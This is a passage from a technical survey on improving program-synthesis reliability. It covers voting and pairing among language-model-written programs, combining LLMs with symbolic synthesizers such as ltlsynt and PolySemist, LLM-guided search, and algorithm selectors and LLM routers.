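Another ten inputs, on which a different pair of versions failed, add less than one failure to either mean. Voting removes every error that only one version makes, because two correct versions outvote it, but it does little about the circle mistake. A single version chosen at random has a 38 percent chance of being one of the 18 that make it, and a group of three has a 31 percent chance of containing at least two.

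Larger groups would do better here. Among groups of five versions, 27 percent would contain at least three of the 18. A vote among all 48 would never fail, because 27 versions are always right. However, larger groups help only because a minority of the versions make the mistake. If 30 of the 48 had used the wrong circle, adding voters would make the wrong answer more likely to win.

For a user who has several programs and cannot rank them, voting mainly protects against a bad choice. It raises the chance of having no failures from 56 to 68 percent and cuts the worst case from 10,469 failures to 419, but the user has to build and run three programs. A user with good evidence about which program is best may do just as well with that one.

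### Voting on 224 problems

The launch program is a single task, so it can't show how often voting helps. Nogueira and colleagues tested voting in their study of twelve models and 224 problems from programming contests. The models wrote each program from a prompt, without tools to run it, and most were small or fairly old by the standards of late 2026. The researchers discarded the 41 percent of programs that failed any of three basic tests.

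Here, reliability means the chance that a program, or a group that votes, passes every test for a problem. It averaged 0.88 for single programs, 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. The researchers compare this gain with the gain that voting would deliver if each program failed at its actual rate but independently of the others:

share of possible gain = (vote − average member) / (independent vote − average member)

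Each term is a reliability. For groups of five, the share is 44 percent and the actual gain was 0.03, so independent failures would have raised reliability to about 0.95.

No ensemble beat the best single model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, which reached 0.98 by itself. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97. The absolute levels are less certain than these comparisons. The study's counts suggest that about 68 percent of the programs that passed the basic tests were fully correct, well below 0.88, and averaging by problem may not fully explain the difference.

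Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On some problems, nearly all the programs failed on the same inputs for the same reason. One problem can be solved in the same time for any input, but many programs used a loop that was too slow for large numbers. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models avoided it.

In other problems, the failures looked different but had a common cause. One task was to determine whether values on a grid are connected. The 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most relied on overall properties, such as the grid's size, instead of examining its layout. Two programs can therefore share a mistake even if they rarely fail on the same test, and a low correlation between their failures on a few tests may not hold on other inputs.

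### Pairs instead of votes

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, studied pairs of programs, where a pair fails only when both programs are wrong on the same input. This arrangement suits systems that can respond safely when the programs disagree. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red when its two programs disagreed.

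The researchers used three contest problems and 14 language models, and compared the results with thousands of programs that people wrote before language models were common. They measured the benefit of pairing by an improvement ratio:

R = average failure rate of single programs / average failure rate of pairs

If single programs fail on one input in 100 and both programs in a pair fail on one in 400, R is 4. If the failures were independent, R would be 100.

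When both programs in a pair came from language models at the same temperature, R was modest. It was highest at the highest temperature, reaching 3.5 on one problem and 4.7 on another. But higher temperatures produced fewer usable programs. On one problem, the number fell from 3,723 at the lowest temperature to 1,964 at the highest.

On the remaining problem, which asks for the prime factors of a factorial, R stayed at about 1.15 whatever the temperature, so a second program prevented only 13 percent of failures. Random variation helped little because most of the models' programs failed on almost every input, possibly by not printing the answer in exactly the required format.

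Pairing a language model's program with a human one gave an R of 2.3, 8.2 or 15.2, depending on the problem, and temperature made no difference. The 8.2 was for the factorial problem, on which 74 percent of the human programs and 19 percent of the models' programs were perfect. Much of that gain may therefore come from the human program being better rather than from the two kinds of program failing on different inputs.

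Almeida and colleagues also report much larger ratios after removing the least reliable programs. Pairs of model-written programs in C++ and Java reached a ratio of 44,378 when the average single program failed on one input in 20,000. This figure is unreliable because it depends on the few programs that failed any test. The test suite had only 5,000 inputs, so a program with any failure fails on at least one input in 5,000, and at least three quarters of the programs must have passed every test. The researchers warn that such estimates can be inflated when few faulty programs remain. They call one ratio of 2.9 million deceptive because the human-written program was responsible for almost all of the pair's reliability.

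### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

Ron et al. and Nogueira et al. both compared programs from similar sources with programs from different ones. The table's figures for Ron et al. cover only pairs in which both versions failed at least once. Lower is better in the Ron et al. column, and higher is better in the Nogueira et al. column.

| What changes | Ron and colleagues: pairs that fail on exactly the same inputs | Nogueira and colleagues: share of possible gain from three-version voting |
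|---|---|---|
| Model or agent system | 65% if the same, 55% if different | 27% if the same, 44% if different |
| Programming language | 63% if the same, 55% if different | 37% if the same, 44% if different |
| Prompt | Not tested | 41% if the same, 44% if different |

Changing the model helps most, especially if the models fail differently. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures, and groups of five programs from these two models achieved 69 percent of the possible gain. Groups of five from one pair of weak models, Ministral 3 and the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder, were less reliable than their average member.

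A change of language has a smaller effect in both studies. It could help with errors that depend on the language, such as numbers that grow too large for their data type, but a programmer who uses the wrong circle in Pascal can make the same mistake in Rust. Almeida and colleagues found larger benefits from mixing languages, although their largest figures are fragile. An unfamiliar language can also lead to more unusable programs. On one of their problems, 66 percent of the Pascal programs were unusable, compared with about 15 percent of those in C, C++ and Java.

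Changing the prompt hardly affects whether programs share mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues tried a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution, and even the last did little to make the programs fail differently. A user who wants programs with different faults should therefore change the model before rewording the prompt.

### Why the two main studies judge voting differently

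Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that voting brings modest gains and that users should test the best single model first. The conclusions differ largely because Ron and colleagues compare voting with a version picked at random, while Nogueira and colleagues compare it with the result expected if failures were independent and with the best single model.

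They also count failures differently. Ron and colleagues count failed inputs, so a very bad version raises the average a lot. Their worst version produced 56 percent of all single-version failures. Without it, voting would reduce the mean only from 173 failures to about 123, instead of from 387 to 131.

Nogueira and colleagues count a program as faulty if it fails even one test. By that measure, voting in groups of three cuts the share of faulty results from 44 to 32 percent in the launch experiment, and from 12 to 10 percent on the contest problems. These reductions are useful but far smaller than independent failures would allow. In both experiments, the best single choice was at least as good as the vote.

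## What a synthesizer of a different kind adds to a language model

Switching from one language model to another removes some shared mistakes but leaves many. A synthesizer that doesn't use a language model might share fewer mistakes with one that does. The largest comparisons between the two kinds use symbolic synthesizers rather than ones that distill programs from neural networks.

### Four kinds of task

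Egolf and colleagues compared GPT-5 and Qwen, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, with a leading symbolic synthesizer in each of four domains:

- reactive synthesis, which asks for a state machine that satisfies formulas about its behaviour over time (ltlsynt)
- syntax-guided synthesis, which asks for a function that satisfies a formula and uses only the operations in a given grammar (cvc5)
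- protocol synthesis, which asks for the missing expressions in a set of rules that several computers follow to coordinate (PolySemist)
- recursive functions, which asks for the missing parts of functions on lists and trees (Cataclyst)

Each method had ten minutes per task, or fifteen for recursive functions, but the hardware differed greatly. The symbolic tools ran on ordinary processors. Qwen ran on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU, and was run repeatedly on the same prompt until a program passed the checker or time ran out. GPT-5 ran on OpenAI's machines, so to compensate, the researchers gave it only one attempt per task, with a medium reasoning setting and a limit of 16,384 output tokens. Neither model received feedback on why a program had failed.

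| Domain | Tasks | Symbolic tool | GPT-5 | Qwen | At least one method | Only language models | Only the symbolic tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive synthesis | 433 | 396 | 229 | 50 | 401 | 5 | 143 |
| Syntax-guided synthesis | 148 | 137 | 143 | 96 | 147 | 10 | 4 |
| Protocols | 171 | 140 | 136 | 102 | 157 | 17 | 16 |
| Recursive functions | 42 | 41 | 41 | 39 | 42 | 1 | 1 |

For reactive synthesis, the models tried two output formats. The table gives each model's better result, except in the last three columns, which count both formats. The 396 solutions from ltlsynt include 42 that could not be checked within ten minutes, but its algorithm is designed to produce only correct machines.

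In the other three domains, GPT-5 and the symbolic tool solved similar numbers of tasks, but each solved some that the other missed. GPT-5 failed on one of the 42 recursive functions and Cataclyst on a different one, so together they solved all of them. The symbolic tools also add little running time. On the tasks it solved, cvc5 took an average of 1.8 seconds, compared with 28.7 for GPT-5.

### A second language model or a symbolic tool

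The protocol results allow the most useful calculation because Egolf and colleagues published the full overlap among the three methods. Suppose a user already has GPT-5, which fails on 35 of the 171 tasks, and can add either PolySemist or Qwen.

| | PolySemist | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, of the 136 tasks that GPT-5 solved | 120 | 97 |
| Solved, of the 35 tasks that GPT-5 failed | 20 | 5 |
| Phi coefficient with GPT-5 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

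PolySemist solves 20 of the 35 tasks that GPT-5 fails, and Qwen solves 5. PolySemist's higher overall success rate explains only part of this difference. If failures were independent, PolySemist would solve about 29 of the 35 tasks and Qwen about 21. PolySemist reaches 70 percent of its expected number and Qwen 24 percent. Qwen's failures therefore overlap with GPT-5's much more than its lower success rate would suggest.

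One likely reason is that a language model often repeats its answers. Qwen gave 16,824 answers to the protocol tasks, but only 7,326 of them were distinct. Its 516 answers for one recursive function included only two different programs, both wrong. PolySemist searches the possible expressions systematically, so it eventually reaches candidates that a language model would rarely write.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The 171 tasks come from only seven protocols, so many of them are probably similar. A second attempt by GPT-5 might have solved some of the 20 tasks that PolySemist added, and a stronger model than Qwen might have added more than five. The required grammar also affected the results. Without it, GPT-5 solved 149 tasks and Qwen solved 133, so some of PolySemist's advantage may come from the form that the answer had to take.

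### Reactive synthesis and newer models

In reactive synthesis, adding the language models to ltlsynt raises the number of solved tasks only from 396 to 401, whereas adding ltlsynt to GPT-5's better set-up raises it from 229 to 399. The phi coefficient for GPT-5 and ltlsynt is about 0.27, slightly lower than for GPT-5 and PolySemist. Even so, GPT-5 solves only 3 of the 37 tasks that ltlsynt fails on, while it adds 16 tasks to PolySemist's total.

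Most of GPT-5's failures in this domain were not errors of logic. Of the 204 tasks it failed in its better format, it ran out of tokens on 72 and made a syntax error on 51. Another 41 answers were too slow to check. The remaining 40 were well formed, but the model checker showed that they violated the formulas. A larger budget and some feedback could plausibly fix many of the failures in the first three groups.

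In *Natural Synthesis*, Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on all 1,586 tasks from the 2025 reactive synthesis competition. For some of these tasks, no correct machine exists, and the right answer is to demonstrate that. The models wrote Verilog, a hardware language that is more compact than the formats in the earlier study. When the model checker rejected a circuit, the researchers gave its counterexample to the language model and asked for a repair.

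| Method | Tasks solved, of 1,586 |
|---|---|
| ltlsynt, the competition winner | 1,297 |
| GPT-5.5, one pass | 1,392 |
| GPT-5.5, up to two repairs | 1,467 |

GPT-5.5 solved only 123 tasks with reasoning switched off. At the medium reasoning setting, which Egolf and colleagues had used for GPT-5, it solved 1,287 in one pass, almost as many as ltlsynt. The highest setting therefore accounts for only a small part of the improvement over GPT-5. The newer model and the more compact language probably account for more, although the two studies also used different sets of tasks.

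Schmitt and colleagues don't report how far the methods overlap, but the totals imply that, with repairs, GPT-5.5 would add at least 170 tasks to those ltlsynt solves, while ltlsynt could add at most 119 to those GPT-5.5 solves. Within months, the language model went from contributing almost nothing to being the better single method.

The two methods also struggle with different specifications. One specification describes a circuit that signals when all of its 27 clients have finished. There are about 134 million combinations of finished and unfinished clients, which can be too many for an algorithm that builds a state machine from the specification. A language model can write a 27-bit register in a few lines. Of 57 specifications like this, each at the largest size in the competition, ltlsynt solved 19 and GPT-5.5 solved an average of 41.

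Some of GPT-5.5's remaining failures are circuits that the model checker couldn't verify in time. A symbolic tool could still help with these, because the way it builds a circuit guarantees that the circuit is correct without a separate check.

### Why these gains don't transfer directly to distillation

A user can solve nearly all the extra tasks in these studies by running both methods and keeping whatever passes, because every domain has a strong checker. Reactive synthesis and protocols use a model checker, and syntax-guided synthesis uses a solver that searches for inputs that violate the formula. The protocol checker covers only a fixed number of computers. The checker for recursive functions is weaker because it searches for counterexamples and can miss one, but earlier manual proofs had confirmed every program that Cataclyst produced on the same tasks.

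These checkers and the symbolic tools all need a formal specification. Distillation is most attractive when the user has only examples, and then the checker is usually weaker.

The methods also fail in different ways. Of ltlsynt's 37 failures, 34 were timeouts and 3 were crashes, so it never returned a wrong machine, whereas MIPS can return a wrong program without warning. The tasks that a search fails on, such as those with long solutions, may not be the ones that distillation fails on, such as those where the network stores information in a continuous variable. PolySemist's 20 extra tasks are evidence that a different kind of method can add a lot, but they don't show how many tasks a distilled synthesizer would add.

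### Putting a language model inside the search

Researchers can use a language model to guide a symbolic synthesizer's search instead of running the two separately. An enumerative synthesizer builds programs from a grammar and tests each one. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, so success depends on trying promising ones first.

Barke, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *HYSYNTH*, ask a language model for a batch of programs, count how often each grammar rule appears in them, and have the search try programs built from common rules earlier. In their main example, the search then has to try about 220,000 programs instead of 450,000. The language model's programs don't have to be correct for this to work.

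However, a simple count ignores where a rule belongs. If every suggested program ends by adding a full stop, the rule for joining text becomes cheap everywhere, not just at the end. Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith (2026), in *Narcissus*, score each rule in context. For a gap in an unfinished program, the score is the sum of four numbers:

- the share of suggestions with the same surrounding structure that use the rule at this point
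- the share of all suggestions that contain the rule anywhere
- a number from 0 to 1 for how well the program's size matches the suggestions
- a constant, set to 1

Suppose 10 of 25 suggestions have the same structure around the gap. If 8 of those 10 use the rule there, 12 of the 25 use it somewhere, and the size scores 0.9, the total is 0.8 + 0.48 + 0.9 + 1 = 3.18. A rule that appears in no suggestion would score 1.9 if the size fits equally well. The search tries such a rule later but never excludes it.

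That constant protects the search from bad suggestions. On 587 tasks about manipulating bits, the language model's own programs solved about 1 percent. Unguided search solved 302 tasks, and Narcissus solved 350. Two searches that used simple rule counts solved 102 and 57, because reaching the rules missing from the suggestions took too much searching. Sampling more programs would reduce this problem, and *HYSYNTH* samples about 100 per task. Even so, the result shows that a language model's mistakes can make a search perform worse than it would without the model.

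*Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* (Egolf and Tripakis, 2026) connects the two more closely. At each gap in a program, its system converts the language model's next-token probabilities into probabilities for the grammar rules. It also tests unfinished programs against known counterexamples. Suppose a function should insert x into a list, but the unfinished program already returns an empty list for an empty input. The result must contain x, so no completion can be correct and the search drops the whole branch.

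They tested the system on 32 recursive functions, with two minutes for each:

| | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0 | 12 |
| Language model restricted to the grammar (best version) | 3 | 21 |
| Search guided by the language model (best version) | 30 | 19 |

The best search without a language model solved 22 tasks. Running it separately alongside the grammar-restricted Qwen2.5 could solve at most 25, since each task would have to be solved by one of the two alone. The joint system solved 30. Narcissus has the same advantage on 100 puzzles from ARC (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), where the task is to find the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. The language model's suggestions solved 15 puzzles, unguided search solved 4, and the guided search solved 40.

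Qwen2.5's score of zero reflects the required format more than the model's ability. None of its 397 unrestricted answers was a valid program in the required grammar. In the earlier comparison by Egolf and colleagues, the same model solved 39 of 42 recursive functions when it was given partial programs to complete and more time, and did not have to follow the grammar.

With Qwen3.6, guiding the search was less effective than restricting the model to the grammar. Egolf and Tripakis suggest that a more confident model may be harder for the search to correct, but they haven't tested this. GPT-5.5 solved all 32 tasks on the first attempt with reasoning, and 31 without it. Egolf and Tripakis designed the system to improve small models that run locally, and it offers little to a user who already has a leading model.

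*ReaComp* (Naik, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to build the symbolic synthesizer itself. Given a small set of worked solutions, coding agents write solvers that run without a language model. A group of these solvers scored 84.7 percent on the hard part of a programming benchmark, 16.3 percentage points more than language models that used extra computation on each task.

Systems like these can solve more tasks, but their programs are less useful for an independent comparison, because a language model that misreads a specification may steer the search towards the same misreading.

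### Written programs against direct prediction

ARC also provides evidence about a method closer to distillation, in which a neural network predicts the missing grid directly instead of a solver writing a program that explains the example grids. This resembles distillation without the extraction step, because the network applies a rule that nobody has written down.

*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024) compares the two approaches under unusually equal conditions. Li, Hu and colleagues trained copies of the same eight-billion-parameter language model on the same artificial puzzles, some to write Python programs and others to predict grids. They then tested the copies on 400 ARC puzzles.

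Programs and direct prediction mostly solved different puzzles. To find out whether this was chance, Li and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds. Only copies trained for the same approach tended to solve the same puzzles. Programs were better at counting and combining several rules, while direct prediction was better at visual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical.

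The researchers combined the approaches by using a program if one reproduced all the examples and a direct prediction otherwise. The last column below is calculated from their results.

| | Programs | Direct prediction | Combined | Either one, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 18.8% | 15.3% | 26.5% | 31.2% |
| More data and computation | 38.0% | 43.0% | 56.8% | 64.7% |

The combined scores are well above those of either approach alone, but below what they would be if the two approaches failed independently and the checker were perfect. Part of the shortfall comes from the weak checker. About 9 percent of the programs that fitted the examples gave the wrong answer on the test grid, and such a program can replace a correct prediction.

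The gain from combining the approaches nearly disappeared when one was weak. On the competition's private puzzles, where computation was limited, programs solved 4 percent, direct prediction solved 18 percent, and the two together solved 19 percent.

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best entries using only one approach scored around 40 percent in that year's ARC competition, and that all the top scores came from combining the two approaches. The 2025 competition used harder puzzles, known as ARC-AGI-2. The winning entry scored 24 percent with a network that trained further on each puzzle's examples, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). Outside the competition, a program that repeatedly checked and revised the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised its score on these puzzles from 31 to 54 percent, but the cost per puzzle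 rose from $0.81 to $31.

By March 2026, the best results were 94.5 percent on the original type of puzzle and 72.9 percent on the harder type. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, attributes them partly to combining different models, which complement each other more than repeated samples from one model do. The scores alone don't show how much of the improvement came from combining models and how much came from better models. On the original puzzles, any further method could now add at most 5.5 percentage points.

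### When a different kind of method adds most

With a strong checker, the number of tasks that a second method adds is

gain = F × r

where F is the number of tasks the first method fails and r is the share of those that the second method solves. The comparisons by Egolf and colleagues show why both numbers matter:

| First method | Second method | F | r | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reactive synthesis | ltlsynt | 204 | 83% | 170 |
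| GPT-5, protocols | PolySemist | 35 | 57% | 20 |
| GPT-5, protocols | Qwen | 35 | 14% | 5 |
| GPT-5, syntax-guided synthesis | cvc5 | 5 | 80% | 4 |
| ltlsynt, reactive synthesis | GPT-5, better format | 37 | 8% | 3 |

GPT-5 fails on only five tasks in the domain of the symbolic tool cvc5. The tool solves four of them, a larger share of failures than PolySemist solves. As language models improve, F shrinks, so even an excellent second method has less to add. The remaining tasks may also be harder for every method, which would lower r.

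The second method has to succeed where the first one fails, but it doesn't have to be better overall. It is most likely to succeed when the first method fails for a reason that doesn't affect the second. For example, a language model's bias toward familiar code doesn't affect a search, and a formula that leads to millions of states can hinder a search without hindering a language model. Both methods may fail if the task is ambiguous or the specification is wrong.

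For distillation, r is likely to be highest on tasks known only from data. MIPS solved 41 percent of the tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed, but nobody has measured r for a distilled synthesizer added to a current agent that has the full data.

The user also has to recognise the extra correct programs. Without a formula, the best available checker may be the source of the examples. If that source is an old program that still runs, the user can run it and each candidate on new inputs and compare the outputs. With a fixed set of old measurements, the user can test candidates only on examples held back from training.

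## Choosing which synthesizer to run

Running both synthesizers on every task solves the most tasks but uses the most compute. A selector saves some of that compute by choosing one synthesizer in advance. Researchers have studied such choices since the 1970s, mainly for programs that solve logic and scheduling problems, and more recently for language models. This section draws its evidence from those fields because nobody seems to have published a selector that chooses between a distilled synthesizer and a language model.

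### Rice's model and the first portfolios

Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, set out the standard model, which appeared as a journal article in 1976. As *Algorithm Selection for Search* (2012) presents it, the model has four parts:

- a set of tasks, x
- features f(x), a list of numbers that describe a task
- a set of algorithms, A
- the performance p(A, x) of each algorithm on each task

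A selector S takes the features f(x) of a task x and returns an algorithm, S(f(x)). A good selector makes p(S(f(x)), x) high on average. Because S receives only the features, it must choose the same algorithm for any two tasks that share them. If only a language model can solve one of those tasks and only distillation can solve the other, every selector that uses these features gets at least one wrong.

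The alternative is to run several algorithms at once. Huberman, Lukose and Hogg (1997) called this an "algorithm portfolio" and allowed some algorithms more processor time than others. Gomes and Selman (2001) studied the same approach. In *SATzilla*, Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) use the term more broadly, for any strategy that draws on several algorithms to solve one problem, including a selector that runs only one.

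### SATzilla

SATzilla is a selector for SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. A SAT solver can finish one formula in milliseconds and need weeks for another of the same size, and different solvers struggle with different formulas. SATzilla handles a new formula in four steps:

1. It runs one or two solvers for a few seconds each, in case the formula is easy. These are the presolvers.
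2. It calculates 48 features. Some are simple counts, such as the number of variables. Others come from trial runs of about a second, such as how much progress a solver makes before it gets stuck.
3. It predicts how long each solver would take.
4. It runs the solver with the shortest predicted time. If that solver crashes, it runs the next best.

If the features take more than 60 seconds to calculate, SATzilla skips the prediction and runs a fixed backup solver.

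The prediction comes from a regression on past runs. Runtimes vary enormously, so SATzilla predicts the logarithm of the runtime, y, as a weighted sum:

y = wᵀφ(x)

Here φ(x) contains selected features and products of pairs of features. The weights come from the formula

w = (δI + ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀy

where each row of Φ describes one past formula, the vector y on the right holds the logarithms of the measured runtimes, and the small constant δ discourages large weights. Each solver has its own weights.

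Some past runs hit the 1,200-second limit before finishing, so their true runtimes are unknown. Leaving them out, or counting them as exactly 1,200 seconds, would make slow solvers look too fast. Xu and colleagues instead estimate how long each unfinished run would have taken, given that it takes more than 1,200 seconds. They then refit the weights and repeat until the estimates converge.

A simpler selector could predict only which solver is fastest, but it would treat all mistakes as equally bad. If the fastest solver takes 10 seconds, choosing one that takes 11 hardly matters, but choosing one that takes an hour does.

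The presolvers alone solved about 63 percent of randomly generated formulas, with one solver running for five seconds and another for two. SATzilla won three gold medals at the 2007 SAT Competition. On a mixture of formula types, it took an average of 159 seconds, compared with 389 for the best single solver, and solved 20 percent more formulas within the time limit. On industrial formulas, it was only 23 percent faster than the best single solver, and calculating the features took 14 seconds on average.

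These results depend on a large training set. Xu and colleagues collected 4,811 formulas, ran seven solvers on them, and used the formulas that at least one solver could finish. *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* (2011) describes a simpler selector that uses nearest neighbours instead of regression. It finds past formulas with similar features and picks a solver that did well on them, but it also needs a large training set.

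### How much of the gap a selector closes

A selector should do better than always using the best single method, and it cannot do better than a perfect selector. Its position between the two is

share of gap closed = (selector − best single) / (perfect selector − best single)

where each term is a number of tasks solved. In the comparison of MIPS with GPT-4 Turbo, MIPS was the best single method with 32 tasks, and a perfect selector would solve 43. An invented selector that solves 40 would close 8/11 of the gap, or 73 percent. Tossing a coin for each task would solve 31 on average and close −9 percent, so a poor selector can be worse than none.

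The share of the gap closed is not very informative when the gap is small. In reactive synthesis, ltlsynt solved 396 tasks and all the methods together solved 401, a gap of five tasks, so a single task changes the share by 20 percentage points.

### Which methods to keep

A method's marginal contribution is the number of tasks the portfolio would lose without it. For MIPS this is 43 − 30 = 13, and for GPT-4 Turbo it is 43 − 32 = 11.

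A weak method can still add a lot to a combination if it solves tasks that the other methods fail. Suppose a third method solves only 5 of the 62 tasks, all among the 19 that MIPS and GPT-4 Turbo both fail. It would add five tasks to the total, while a method that solves 31 tasks would add none if MIPS or GPT-4 Turbo already solved each of them.

Marginal contribution is misleading when two methods are near-copies. If two versions of a language model solve the same 30 tasks, each contributes zero, yet removing both could lose many tasks. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, corrects for this. It imagines adding the methods one at a time, counts how many tasks each method adds when it joins, and averages over every possible order. With n methods, the value for method i is

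Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other methods, |S| is the size of S, and v(S) is the number of tasks that at least one method in S solves.

MIPS adds 32 tasks if it comes first and 13 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 22.5. GPT-4 Turbo adds 30 if it comes first and 11 if it comes second, so its value is 20.5. The two values add up to 43. When v counts tasks in this way, the calculation divides each task equally among the methods that solve it.

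Both measures assume that the selector is perfect or that every method runs. A real selector sometimes picks a weak method by mistake, so including that method can lose more tasks than it adds. SATzilla therefore tests subsets of its solvers on formulas held back from training and keeps the subset that performs best. The version for random formulas kept three of seven solvers.

### Routing among language models

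Selectors for language models, usually called routers, read a prompt and choose which model should answer it. They have so far done worse than SATzilla. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, tested routers on a pool of 20 small language models. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores, from which the last column follows:

| Choice of model | Average score | Share of gap closed |
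|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 68.0 | 0% |
| RouterDC, the weakest router | 61.3 | −28% |
| Avengers, the best router | 71.9 | 17% |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1 | 22% |
| Perfect selector | 91.6 | 100% |

A fixed table that assigns one model to each dataset beats every router. Li and colleagues suggest that much of what routers learn is therefore coarse, such as whether a prompt concerns mathematics or code. The routers often fail when only one or a few models answer correctly, which is when the choice of model matters most.

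Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, found much the same with 21 routers on five benchmarks. The top five differed by an average of 0.22 percentage points, and a simple nearest-neighbour router was always among the top two. Even the best configurations scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect selector. On one benchmark, the researchers used about 13 times as much training data and a larger network to read the prompts, and trained that network for routing, but accuracy rose by only 1.24 points on average. They suggest that a router may need to see part of a model's attempt, because the prompt alone doesn't show which model will get stuck.

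Task type can sometimes be enough to make the choice. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) ran 14 models on 294 questions. The best single model missed 29 questions that another model answered correctly, and a fixed table assigning one model to each of seven task types recovered 21 of them. But Lee chose the table using the same 294 questions, so it would probably do worse on new ones. Lee also ran everything twice with identical settings, and 5.4 percent of the individual results changed, so a router's lead of a point or two may be noise.

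Commercial routers do no better. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six of them in 14 settings. None beat a random choice between two well-chosen models at the same average cost, and the worst was 10.5 points less accurate. Part of the trouble is that the strong model isn't most useful on the hardest prompts. In a standard model of test scores, the gain from using a strong model of ability θ₁ instead of a weak one of ability θ₂ is

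σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d)

where d is the difficulty of the prompt and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With abilities of 2 and 0, the gain is 46 percentage points at a difficulty of 1 but only 4 points at a difficulty of 5, where both models usually fail. The same applies to synthesizers. A hard task is a reason to add distillation only if distillation has a real chance of solving it.

### Unfamiliar tasks

Routers tend to do worst on kinds of task missing from their training data. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Router*, trained routers on single-turn coding problems and then tested them on tasks that require an agent to work through a codebase. Four lightweight routers scored between 9 and 21 percent, while choosing at random scored 31 percent. On the single-turn problems, the same routers had beaten every individual model.

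The researchers' own router also records which models succeed as it works. It scored 62.5 percent on the unfamiliar jobs, the highest of the routers tested, but an updated run of GPT-5.4, one of the models in its pool, scored 75 percent alone.

*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) examines why this happens. Many routers look for past prompts with a similar meaning. When the researchers removed a prompt's own family from the training data, most of its nearest neighbours came from a single other family, which was often a poor guide to the best model. On one benchmark, routing by nearest neighbours then scored 0.6615 (accuracy minus a penalty for cost), while always using the best single model scored 0.6618. Comparing prompts by the internal state of a language model that had read them, instead of by meaning, raised the score to 0.7007.

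Routers don't always fail on new tasks. In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025), RouterDC scored only 39 percent on an unfamiliar set of coding problems, while the largest model scored 69 percent and the study's own router scored 68 percent. *VL-RouterBench* (2025), which covers models that handle images, reports that RouterDC's overall score fell only from 73.3 to 68.9 on new datasets. How much the new tasks differ from the training tasks probably matters as much as which router is used.

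### Features for a distiller and a language model

A selector for this pair would need features that predict which synthesizer will succeed. The table lists some candidates. The last two are warnings from the distiller, which appear only after it starts running.

| Feature or warning | Why it might help | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete data | MIPS needs bits or integers | Untested as a predictor, since all 62 benchmark tasks have discrete data |
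| Number of examples | A network may need millions, while a language model can start from a description | Proposal |
| Need for memory | More stored bits make extraction harder | Suggestive: MIPS found the parity of the last three bits but not the last four |
| Quality of the prose specification | A language model may guess at missing details | Missing details do cause wrong programs, but no selector has used this feature |
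| Training short of perfect accuracy | The network hasn't learned the task | Untested for MIPS |
| Poor lattice fit | MIPS may assign hidden states to the wrong integers | Seen in some failures afterwards, but not tested as a predictor |

The accuracy warning is untested because the benchmark in *Opening the AI Black Box* excludes every task on which training fell short. There is related evidence from transformers, where Huang and colleagues' method worked far better on networks that could handle longer inputs. A user could test whether a network handles longer inputs before running extraction.

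The published MIPS results allow a small test of two features known in advance, the data type and the number of input lists. MIPS solved 11 of the 20 tasks on bits, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 10. On the 42 integer tasks, MIPS solved 21 and GPT-4 Turbo solved 20. A selector that used only the data type would therefore always pick MIPS and solve no more tasks than MIPS alone. Using the number of input lists would give the same result, because MIPS is one task ahead on tasks with one list and one ahead on tasks with two.

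Choosing a method by task family helps little when the selector can't use the result of the task it is choosing for. The grouping used earlier to remove near-copies puts the 62 tasks into 25 families. If the selector chooses for each task using only the results from the rest of its family, with MIPS as the default, it solves 33 tasks and closes 9 percent of the gap. It correctly chooses GPT-4 Turbo for minimum and maximum, but wrongly chooses it for binary addition because GPT-4 Turbo solved addition in base 6. A selector that uses the better method for each family, and MIPS when they tie, solves 42 tasks and closes 91 percent of the gap. That is a less fair test, because each choice uses the result of the task being scored, and 14 of the families contain only that one task.

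Sixty-two tasks are too few to train a selector, and a current coding agent would solve a different subset of them. A quick trial may be more informative than any description of the task. For example, a linear regression on the examples takes seconds and would identify many of the linear rules at which MIPS excels. If the regression fits perfectly, the user may already have the rule and need neither synthesizer.

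### Splitting the time

A user can also give one method a short trial and switch if it fails. Suppose method A takes 1 minute on 60 percent of tasks and 60 minutes on the rest, while method B always takes 20 minutes. Running A for one minute and then B gives these averages:

| Strategy | Calculation | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 60 | 24.6 minutes |
| B alone | 20 | 20 minutes |
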